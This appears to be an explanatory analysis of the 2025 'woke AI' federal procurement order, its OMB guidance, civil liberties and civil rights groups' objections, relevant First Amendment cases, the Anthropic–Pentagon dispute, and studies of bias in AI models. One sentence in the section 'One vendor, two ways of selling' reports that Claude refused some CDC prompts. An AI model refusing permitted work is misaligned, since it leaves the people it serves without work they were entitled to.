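# How civil liberties and civil rights groups responded to the federal "woke AI" procurement order

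## What does the "woke AI" order require, and which groups responded?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025 to limit which artificial intelligence (AI) systems the US government may buy. "Woke" began as a word for alertness to racial injustice, and critics now use it for progressive views on race and gender. The order covers large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Federal agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An executive order binds agencies that answer to the president but not private companies, so this one affects AI developers only if they want to sell to the government. It was the first explicit US attempt to shape how AI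 behaves ideologically, as The Star reported in *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025).

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day as the order. The plan, a 28-page national strategy, has its own passage on ideological bias in the AI that government buys, and early commenters sometimes conflated the two documents. Civil liberties and civil rights organisations developed three main objections to the order: that it discriminates by viewpoint, that it discourages companies from working against discriminatory AI, and that nobody can write neutrality into a contract. Each objection depends on particular words in the order and later guidance, and some of those words weaken the critics' case.

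### What the order counts as bias

Trump justifies the order in its opening section by arguing that Americans will use AI to learn and get information, and that a model with a built-in ideology or social agenda can give them distorted answers. He names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one such ideology and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI".

DEI usually means programmes through which employers and universities try to recruit people from groups they have tended to leave out, and to treat them fairly. The order defines DEI differently for AI, where it includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes incorporating concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

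Hardly anyone would defend a model that falsifies facts or discriminates, but incorporating a concept is less clearly wrong. On a plain reading, a model that accurately explains to a student what sociologists mean by systemic racism has incorporated the concept. "Incorporation" might mean something narrower, such as building the idea into the model's own judgments, but nothing in the text settles the point. DEI is also missing from the order's formal definitions in section 2. Its meaning appears only in the statement of purpose, so an official applying the later rules must take it from there.

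The order's opening section cites three incidents without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first incident matches a 2024 episode in which Google's image generator depicted the Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers as Black, as Route Fifty reported in *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025). The first two examples concern pictures, although the order's rules cover models that answer in natural language.

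A senior White House official told reporters that DEI was the "main" focus of the order, Route Fifty reported. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lists the order alongside Trump's other actions to end DEI programmes across the government.

### The two principles and their qualifications

Truth-seeking means that an LLM must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and its answers must make any uncertainty clear when the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts.

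The order's ideological neutrality principle requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bans manipulating their answers to promote "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not deliberately build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, except where the user has asked for those judgments or can easily see them. A model can therefore write a speech in favour of affirmative action if an official asks for one.

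Several provisions in the order soften these rules, and the later arguments depend on them. The order left the details to guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. That guidance had to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways. It also had to let vendors meet the second principle's requirement of transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before users type anything), the model's specifications, its evaluations or other relevant documents. The order provides no comparable way to comply with the truth-seeking principle.

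The exception and the disclosure route let a developer comply with much of the neutrality principle by disclosing the political judgments it has built into its model. But the ban on manipulating answers in favour of dogmas is in a separate sentence that has no exception. If a company published a system prompt telling its model to portray historical groups as racially mixed, it would have a good argument under the sentence that contains the exception but a poor one under the ban on manipulation.

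The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, acknowledged in an early analysis, *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), that these provisions give companies "wiggle room". But it worried that the administration might use the threat of lost contracts to force bigger changes if an offending answer went viral. The order's text neither authorises such pressure nor guards against it.

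Trump also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market. This sentence is in the order's statement of purpose and doesn't limit what other agencies may do. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from deceptive advertising, proposed a policy statement on "AI accuracy" that concerns commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The advocacy group Free Press and other digital rights organisations filed comments against it, according to Truthout's *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for Woke AI*.

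Every new federal contract for an LLM must require compliance with the order's principles. If a vendor fails to comply after "a reasonable period to cure" the problem and the agency terminates the contract for that reason, the vendor must pay the cost of decommissioning the system, which the order does not cap. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a vendor with a grievance would have to rely on the contract, a statute or the Constitution.

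### The OMB memo

OMB had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue its guidance. It issued Memorandum M-26-04 three weeks late, on 11 December. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to get enough information from each vendor to determine whether an LLM complies.

Every solicitation for an LLM must request four things:

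- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, a summary that typically covers training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for end users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback on outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do.

This is a light burden. Many developers already publish at least some of the required information, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

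An agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use the model, and Vought mentions public-facing systems as a likely case. It can ask about training steps that affect factual accuracy, the system prompt's instructions for questions on which reliable information is missing or open to interpretation, and the kinds of output that safety filters block. It can also ask about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, and about the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using paired prompts on political topics. Agencies can request details of any changes a reseller made to the developer's product, and of modifications a company made to comply with the regulations of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which is broad enough to include state AI laws. Agencies should not demand model weights, the numerical parameters that determine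 how a model turns input into output, where practicable.

Vought advised agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring warned contractors that failing to meet a material requirement could also lead to bid protests, suspension from federal contracting, or liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors who knowingly bill it falsely.

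The memo has wide exclusions. It does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there as far as practicable. It also does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administrative work, or agencies' regulation of AI outside government. Agencies need not apply it to models they acquire under a free, open-source licence, but they should do their own checks before using one. For image and voice generators, agencies should draw on the guidance "where practicable". Crowell & Moring found this looseness notable, given Trump's complaints about altered pictures.

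New solicitations had to include the contract terms from the day the memo was issued. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, which must include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also amend existing contracts to include the terms, at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

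Vought's guidance is far drier in tone than the order. It uses the word "woke" only as part of the order's title, as Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and leaves out decommissioning costs. These omissions don't change the order, which still names DEI and instructs agency heads to put the decommissioning term in their contracts.

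Crowell & Moring correctly read the memo as a disclosure rule that bars no particular model, but an agency must still judge whether a model complies, and the memo sets no threshold for deciding. In the legal publication Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised the memo as too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

### The groups and their first statements

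The civil liberties groups work mainly on speech, privacy and the limits of government power. The best known is the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates and lobbies over constitutional rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are nonprofits that specialise in technology. The Brennan Center shares these groups' concern about censorship.

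Most of the groups' first statements were about the AI Action Plan. The ACLU's statement, issued on 23 July 2025 by senior policy counsel Cody Venzke, had one sentence on procurement. Venzke warned that limiting contractors to systems "free from top-down ideological bias", as the plan provides, "may have downstream impacts on free speech". Route Fifty then quoted "downstream impacts" in a headline about the order, though its article correctly tied the remark to the plan. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), published the same day as the ACLU's statement, does not mention the order.

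Iyer (2025) collected two more early responses in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. Samir Jain of CDT objected, also in a statement on the plan, that the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth". Kit Walsh of EFF criticised a part of "the executive order", but the title Walsh gave for that part belongs to a section of the plan. This matters a little because Walsh was attacking language about which developers the government contracts with, whereas the order governs which models it buys. The Brennan Center published an analysis of the order itself on 1 August, CDT published two posts analysing it on 8 August, and EFF (2025) published another that month.

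The civil rights groups focus on discrimination in housing, lending, work and health care. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology, part of the coalition the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, responded to both the order and the plan on 23 July. "There is no such thing as woke AI," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, the center's senior director, who called the order "a license to discriminate for profit". Two days later the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), the trade association for 200 fair housing and justice organisations, opposed the order by name but commended parts of the plan. Its president, Lisa Rice, argued that training data often reflects discrimination in society, so developers have to test models for bias and correct it.

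The two camps differ in emphasis. CDT describes its mission as advancing both civil rights and civil liberties, and the ACLU's first statement gave more space to biased AI systems than to speech. EFF's August post called the order censorship and also argued, much as Rice had, that work against bias makes models more accurate. The Leadership Conference's first statement, by contrast, contains no free speech argument.

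In April 2026, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) filed joint comments on a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The clause would write the principles into federal AI contracts. In August, CDT, EFF and EPIC filed comments on a revised draft, this time with the advocacy group Upturn (EPIC, 2026).

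## Does the order violate the First Amendment?

The First Amendment generally forbids viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. Courts apply that rule strictly when officials regulate private speech, but much more loosely, or not at all, when the government speaks for itself or decides what to buy. Because the order governs purchasing, its opposition to DEI isn't enough to show that it violates the First Amendment. The groups needed to show that the order would control speech the government isn't paying for.

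### How the groups built the argument

The groups' statements together form a First Amendment argument, though no group set out the whole of it in one place. It starts with the claim that the order disfavours particular views. Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, said the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but not right-leaning ones (Oremus, 2025, *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, The Washington Post). Jain suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", a label that itself expresses a point of view.

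Jain is right that the order's examples all come from the left. The rule itself is more even-handed, since a ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" covers conservative judgments too, and "such as DEI" allows for other dogmas. Still, a vendor knows that the ideas the order lists will get it into trouble and has to guess which others will. In their April 2026 comments, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC made the same complaint about the draft contract clause, which repeats the reference to DEI.

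The next premise is that federal contracts are valuable enough to change how companies build their models. EFF argued that lucrative contracts can push developers to add features or biases they would otherwise leave out. The Brennan Center pointed to the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, which it expected to lead to bigger multiyear deals. These agreements show that developers want government work, but not that any developer has altered a model to get it, and neither group gave an example.

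The groups then had to link the AI products sold to the government to those the public uses. EFF said that changes made for government customers "often roll down to the user" and that 60 percent of Americans get information from LLMs. The Brennan Center described how this might happen. A company could block prompts on risky subjects, instruct its model to recognise only two sexes, or have it treat Trump's executive orders as authoritative. It could also train the model on articles that deny climate science or vilify transgender people.

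Blocking is a crude method: in 2024 ChatGPT would not answer prompts about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, but users could get a response by adding his middle initial. The Brennan Center worried more about the other methods, because the answers they produced would still sound objective. A student using ChatGPT to research climate change would probably get much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency employee assessing grant applications. The ACLU's Cody Venzke similarly feared that the AI Action Plan's procurement language might censor AI output about race, gender, climate or inequality.

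These predictions date from the summer of 2025, months before the OMB memo. The memo's minimum requirements don't oblige a vendor to change any of its model's answers. A vendor would face pressure to change them only if an agency judged that the model didn't comply, or if the vendor feared that an agency would.

According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, CDT said the Supreme Court has ruled that the government can't use its spending to control contractors' speech outside the scope of the contract. EFF said the government may not use its buying power to influence what services and information the public can get, but conceded that it may choose to buy only services that reflect its own viewpoints. Jain also allowed that the government has some latitude to set standards for products it buys, as long as any speech restrictions relate to the purpose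 it uses them for.

If EFF's concession is right, an agency can insist on a chatbot that never mentions systemic racism, and the constitutional objection depends almost entirely on what happens to the versions other people use.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the case that most helps the government, and none of the groups cited it in their first statements. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. Clinics could still give that advice if they kept it physically and financially separate from the funded project. The majority reasoned that the government was not discriminating by viewpoint when it chose to pay for one activity and not another. Courts and lawyers now often treat *Rust* as a case about government speech, meaning the government's freedom to choose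 a viewpoint when the message is its own.

CDT's rule comes closest to *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), although Axios's report of CDT's statement names no case. Congress had offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, but most recipients had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement 6–2. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money as leverage over speech outside the programme. An organisation can't profess a belief while doing government-funded work and disown it elsewhere, so the requirement also governed what recipients said with their own money. The decision applied the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which limits the government's power to make a benefit or contract depend on giving up a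 constitutional right.

*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) arose after the commissioners of a Kansas county ended the contract of a rubbish hauler who had often criticised them. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing existing government work in retaliation for speaking on matters of public concern. Judges must weigh that protection against the government's legitimate interests as a contracting party. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection, which would matter to an AI developer that has never sold to the government.

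In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun-rights advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. It held that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade, but may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

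In June 2026, EFF relied on *Umbehr* and *Vullo* in a different dispute, between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon. It joined *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), a friend-of-the-court filing led by the free speech group FIRE, in support of Anthropic. The brief cites neither *Rust* nor the 2013 decision.

The first statements on the order largely left out the question of whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's protected speech. FIRE, EFF and their co-signers took it up, arguing that a developer's choices about training and safeguards are expressive, much like a newspaper's choices about what to print. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection and ranking of posts as expression. The Court hasn't decided whether that reasoning extends to language models. If it doesn't,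 a vendor would have a much weaker claim against the order, though users might still argue that the government had interfered with their access to information.

### One vendor, two ways of selling

Suppose someone asks a company's public chatbot why Black women in the United States die in childbirth at higher rates than white women. The chatbot lists several explanations researchers have proposed, including systemic racism. A federal health agency wants to buy the chatbot but tells the company that this answer breaks the neutrality principle.

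In the first arrangement, the company builds a separate federal version with a system prompt that leaves out systemic racism, and it keeps the public version unchanged. This puts it in much the same position as the clinics in *Rust*, because it accepts a limit on the work the government pays for but can say what it likes elsewhere. The 2013 decision doesn't help the company, because the condition applies only to work under the contract. The federal version may give the agency a worse answer, perhaps one that breaks the order's own truth-seeking principle, but the First Amendment doesn't protect agencies from that.

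Both arrangements in this example already exist in practice. The Pentagon has used "Claude Gov", a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts.

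In the second arrangement, the company sells one model to everyone and retrains it, so the explanation disappears for the public as well as for the agency. Because federal money has changed what private users read, the company could argue that the condition reaches beyond the contract, as the anti-prostitution pledge did.

The government would reply that the order covers only the model it buys, and that the company chose to save money by selling a single product. This is a good reply because the company might solve its problem quickly by writing a second system prompt, whereas an AIDS charity could not have reorganised itself to both hold the required belief and not hold it. The company would have a better case if the agency's demand required changes in training, which make a second version more expensive, or if officials had discouraged it from keeping two versions. Otherwise, a court could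 easily treat the change to the public chatbot as the company's own business decision.

In the Brennan Center's scenario, a chatbot's answer goes viral and an official threatens to cancel the company's contract unless it changes its public chatbot. The Brennan Center thought such a threat could violate the First Amendment, and *Umbehr* and *Vullo* would both support the company. Nobody would need to prove an indirect effect, because the threat would be aimed at speech outside the contract. However, a court could forbid the threat and leave the order in place.

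### The replies

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gave an unusually full legal defence of the order in the podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). He found the order's opening section offensive and said people could reasonably oppose the policy on principle, but he thought the order "pretty clearly" counted as government speech. He argued that the government may have a view about which model is most useful for its own purposes, and that a company can still sell what he jokingly called "WokeGPT" to anyone else.

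Rozenshtein also doubted that the order would change public models much. Developers train a base model on a huge amount of text, and he argued that removing or adding an ideology at that stage is very hard. Changing the system prompt takes little work, and a company can give different customers different prompts. He thought most vendors would find it easier to disclose their prompts, as the order allows, than to alter a model.

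Rozenshtein saw little constitutional problem with requiring the disclosure itself. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, and he put a system prompt in that category. A buyer also has an obvious reason to ask what it is buying.

Rozenshtein's defence of the order as a purchasing rule is strong, but it overlooks that developers also shape a model's behaviour after base training, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and ratings. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher in the same discussion, said she had seen people raise First Amendment concerns about this step. Rozenshtein's reading of the disclosure route is also somewhat generous, since the order separately bans manipulation. He conceded the point EFF's argument rests on, which is that someone could bring a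 First Amendment claim over the order's effects on how models communicate with ordinary users if those spillover effects were huge.

R Street, a free-market think tank, reached a similar legal conclusion with less enthusiasm. It argued that the order and the AI Action Plan don't directly regulate how companies build or use LLMs, so they are unlikely to change the course of the market or conflict with the First Amendment. But it warned that letting the government decide what counts as ideological bias "could set a dangerous precedent". A later administration could use the same rule against different ideas. R Street also wrote that the effort to police DEI appears to be forcing an ideological shift onto the industry, which is hard to reconcile with its prediction about the market. If that shift reaches commercial products, critics would have an initial basis for arguing that the order violates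 the First Amendment.

Two other analysts told Oremus that the order was milder than they had feared. Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute expected companies to find it "straightforward to comply with". Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI called the text "pretty reasonable" and liked the disclosure option, but warned that ideological pressure in enforcement would set a bad precedent. Neither works for a free speech group, and no prominent free speech group seems to have defended the order. FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, was sceptical, and R Street quoted his warning that things get "hairy" when the government decides what such principles mean in practice.

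### The Anthropic case

The government's clash with Anthropic gave the groups a real dispute over AI, contracts and speech, although it didn't arise from the order. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate it a "supply-chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

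The ACLU and CDT backed Anthropic on 16 March in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) said their brief would put the company's speech in context by explaining why its stand on surveillance mattered. The brief covers the personal data that agencies buy, what AI could do with that data, and the weakness of existing privacy law. It cites none of the four Supreme Court decisions on funding, contracts and coercion. It supports the claim that Anthropic was speaking about a matter of great public concern, but does not address what kinds of answers the government may require from a model.

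Two courts have since disagreed about why the government acted. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the Pentagon had worked with the company for two years under similar restrictions. In its memo justifying the designation, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

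The D.C. Circuit, reviewing a designation under a different statute, ruled for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. He noted that the company had spoken publicly about AI safety for years and had still won a $200 million contract in July 2025. Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she found that no statute authorised the action, so she didn't reach the speech question.

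Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

In their April comments, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC treated the order and the action against Anthropic as parts of one effort to pressure AI companies through federal purchasing. The two may be linked politically, but they raise different legal questions. Anthropic alleged that it was punished for public criticism, and the punishment extended to private companies' dealings with one another. Lin held that this went well beyond the government's power as a contracting party, and noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor. An agency that declined to buy a model under the order would be exercising that freedom, so her ruling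 offers the order's opponents limited help.

Katsas's reasoning could help the government more. If losing work for refusing a contract term is a commercial matter, an agency could say the same about a vendor that refuses the neutrality terms. But Katsas was deciding whether the government had retaliated, and an "all lawful uses" term doesn't single out any opinion. A vendor challenging the order would argue that the neutrality terms themselves discriminate by viewpoint, whatever the agency's motive for enforcing them.

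### Why no court has ruled on the order

Nobody appears to have sued over Executive Order 14319. Another order with a similar target, signed on 26 March 2026, restricts DEI activities by federal contractors, and HR Dive reported that five groups challenged it on free speech and due process grounds. In September 2026 the ACLU and others also sued the National Institutes of Health on behalf of researchers, alleging that it screens grants for disfavoured views with a list of 235 keywords. One of the ACLU's lawyers, Olga Akselrod, accepted that the agency can choose which topics to fund, but said it can't reject projects because of the views it expects them to express. Neither case will settle what the government may demand from a chatbot it buys for its own use.

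AI developers are the obvious plaintiffs, but they have good reasons not to sue. Rozenshtein doubted that a large AI company would want to sue a potential customer. The Brennan Center thought that the cost of long litigation and the administration's record of retaliation might make companies comply. Members of the public could sue over changes to their chatbot, but they would have to trace those changes to the government. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing because they had not adequately linked federal pressure to platforms' decisions to remove posts.

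## Would the order make AI more discriminatory?

The civil rights groups' main fear was that an order treating DEI as a distortion would discourage developers from removing discrimination from their models. This objection doesn't depend on the First Amendment. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference said there is "no such thing as woke AI". She treated bias as a product fault, contrasting AI that "discriminates and gives biased responses" with AI that "actually works for real people". Her examples of biased AI were models that lead to worse health care, refused home loans and qualified candidates losing out on jobs.

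EFF argued on technical grounds that a model learns the patterns in its data, including those left by past discrimination. If police have made a disproportionate number of arrests in a Black neighbourhood, a tool trained on arrest records will tend to recommend sending more officers there. EFF also argued that race and gender aren't objective criteria for hiring or convicting anyone, so a model that relies on them makes more mistakes. It concluded that efforts to reduce "bias-induced errors" will make models more accurate.

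Put that way, the conclusion is almost true by definition, because removing errors always improves accuracy. EFF still needed to show that the methods developers use remove more errors than they add.

### Where EFF's figures come from

EFF supported its argument with two figures about Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. It wrote that 80 percent of the inmates in the generator's images had darker skin, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. It also wrote that over 90 percent of the judges in its images were men, although 34 percent of US judges are women.

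These numbers come originally from Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). Its reporters generated 300 images for each of 14 jobs and three crime-related words, or 5,100 in all. They calculated the average colour of the facial skin in each image and sorted the images into the six skin types that dermatologists use, counting the three darkest types as darker skin. They judged each person's gender by eye.

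The judge comparison holds up well. Only about 3 percent of the pictured judges were women, so EFF's "over 90 percent" was cautious.

The prison comparison is wrong. Bloomberg attributed its claim that people of colour make up "less than half" of prisoners to the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which is responsible for about 12 percent of US prisoners. *Prisoners in 2023*, a Justice Department report (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025), covers everyone serving more than a year in state or federal prison at the end of 2023. Of these prisoners, 33 percent were Black, 31 percent white and 23 percent Hispanic. Adding Native American and Asian prisoners brings people of colour to about 59 percent. The claim also fails for federal prisons alone, where 30 percent of inmates were white in September 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals in the Federal Bureau of Prisons*.

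The mistake probably comes from how the Federal Bureau of Prisons counts prisoners. It reports ethnicity separately from race, as the menu on its *Inmate Race* page shows, so a Hispanic prisoner can appear as white in the race figures. With the right baseline, the gap between the pictures and the prison population shrinks from more than 30 percentage points to about 20. This comparison is still rough because, as Bloomberg warned, skin tone isn't the same as race. Bloomberg's fast-food result is better evidence of stereotyping, since 70 percent of the pictured workers had darker skin, while 70 percent of real US fast-food workers are white.

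This evidence describes one image generator in 2023. A later paper, *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2026), tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 93 identities that carry a social stigma. The newest version produced skin tones about 14 percent darker than the earlier versions did, so the problem hadn't faded with time. But all three date from 2022 and 2023, and none is a current model.

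### What newer language models do in hiring

EFF also wrote that LLMs recommend less prestigious jobs for people of color. Recent hiring tests complicate both sides' arguments.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with a method that economists developed to detect discrimination by employers. The researchers gave each model matched applications that differed in the race or gender they signalled, using more than 24,000 paired job postings per model, and compared the decisions. Older models had favoured white candidates. Every model from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured Black candidates by a statistically significant 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither gender. The researchers concluded that a screener that favours either group fails the basic test of equal treatment.

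The gaps can be much larger when the test is more like real hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar preference for women in five models that read Japanese CVs.

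These studies don't show that discrimination against women has ended. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men with identical CVs, but recommended paying the women less. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that an audit's design can affect the result about as much as the bias it is meant to measure, so the size of any one gap should be treated with caution. Hiring tests also can't establish what a model would do when recommending a criminal sentence, or when race is signaled by something other than a name, such as dialect.

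EFF is still right that models treat people unequally for reasons that have nothing to do with merit. But the usual account, that models copy old prejudices from their data, doesn't easily explain a preference opposite to those prejudices. Developers may have overcorrected when they trained models to avoid offensive or biased answers. The differences the Japanese study found between models are consistent with this, but its design couldn't establish the cause. If overcorrection is the cause, the administration has a point about hiring as well as about pictures.

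This is no reason for developers to do less work on bias, since someone has to look for a bias of this kind before anyone can remove it, whichever group it favours. Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate stopped working once they added realistic details. They reduced the gaps in every setting they tested by finding the patterns in the model's internal calculations that track race and gender, and neutralising them while the model runs.

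### Hiring decisions and pictures

The groups often write about reducing bias as if it were one activity. But stopping a model from marking down a job applicant because of her name is different from deciding how many women should appear when a user asks for pictures of judges, and the order's text treats the two differently.

The White House counted discrimination by race or sex as part of DEI, so a developer who stops a CV screener from favouring one race is removing something the order condemns. Karvonen and Marks's method fits this reading because it makes the model ignore race without teaching it any theory about society. The OMB memo also lets agencies ask vendors for the results of their bias tests. The text of the order gives developers no reason to stop correcting unequal treatment in hiring, and arguably gives them a reason to correct more of it.

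The order also counts manipulating representation as DEI. The administration argues that this makes models less truthful. Trump wrote that one model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because its developer had trained it to put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy, and the White House fact sheet repeated the charge. The administration is right about historical figures. The Founding Fathers were white men, and a picture that shows otherwise is wrong unless the user asked for it.

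For a request such as "a judge", which has no single right answer, the same adjustment can improve accuracy. Bloomberg's 300 pictures of judges included about nine women, but a set that matched the profession would have had about 102. If a developer applied a crude rule that half of all people in pictures must be women, the set would have 150, which is too many but closer to reality than nine. The same rule would make half the pictures of the Founding Fathers false. EFF's claim about accuracy therefore holds for the judges but not the Founders, and the order's phrase about manipulating representation doesn't distinguish between them. The order's truth-seeking principle might protect the correction to the judges, though a cautious vendor may not want to rely on that.

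This matters less than it might because the order's binding rules don't cover pure image generators. It is harder to say whether they cover chatbots that also make pictures.

Language models can have the same trouble with facts. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argued that treating every group identically is sometimes a mistake, citing examples such as the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should, separating questions of fact from questions of value. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models do worse on these questions. A model that has learned never to distinguish between men and women may get the draft question wrong.

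The groups' fear that the order will discourage useful work is most plausible for disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether intended or not. For example, a screening model that never sees an applicant's race might still reject more Black applicants because it gives a lot of weight to postcode. A developer who notices this might reduce that weight and explain the change in its own documents with phrases criticized in the order, such as "systemic racism". The groups would call the change fixing a flaw, but an official could call it an adjustment made for racial reasons, and the order does not settle who is right.

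Trump had already declared in Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, called this "obviously not a correct statement of the law" as it stands. They also consider disparate impact much more important for algorithms than deliberate discrimination, since there is rarely evidence of anyone's intent behind software. A company that wants federal contracts could reasonably decide that looking for disparate impact isn't worth the trouble. EFF predicted that the procurement order would force developers to roll back such efforts, but it didn't name any developers that had done so.

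### How the federal safeguards changed

Much of what the groups wanted from government was already gone when Trump signed the procurement order. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a broad AI order that required OMB to set minimum rules for agencies' own use of the technology. Those rules had to cover "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination".

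OMB published them on 28 March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. If an agency used AI in a way that affected people's rights, such as screening applicants for housing or benefits, it had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep checking it for discrimination. Agencies that couldn't comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless they got a waiver or an extension. In the Leadership Conference's *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future*, the group's president, Maya Wiley, welcomed the memo and said it reflected the civil rights community's priorities.

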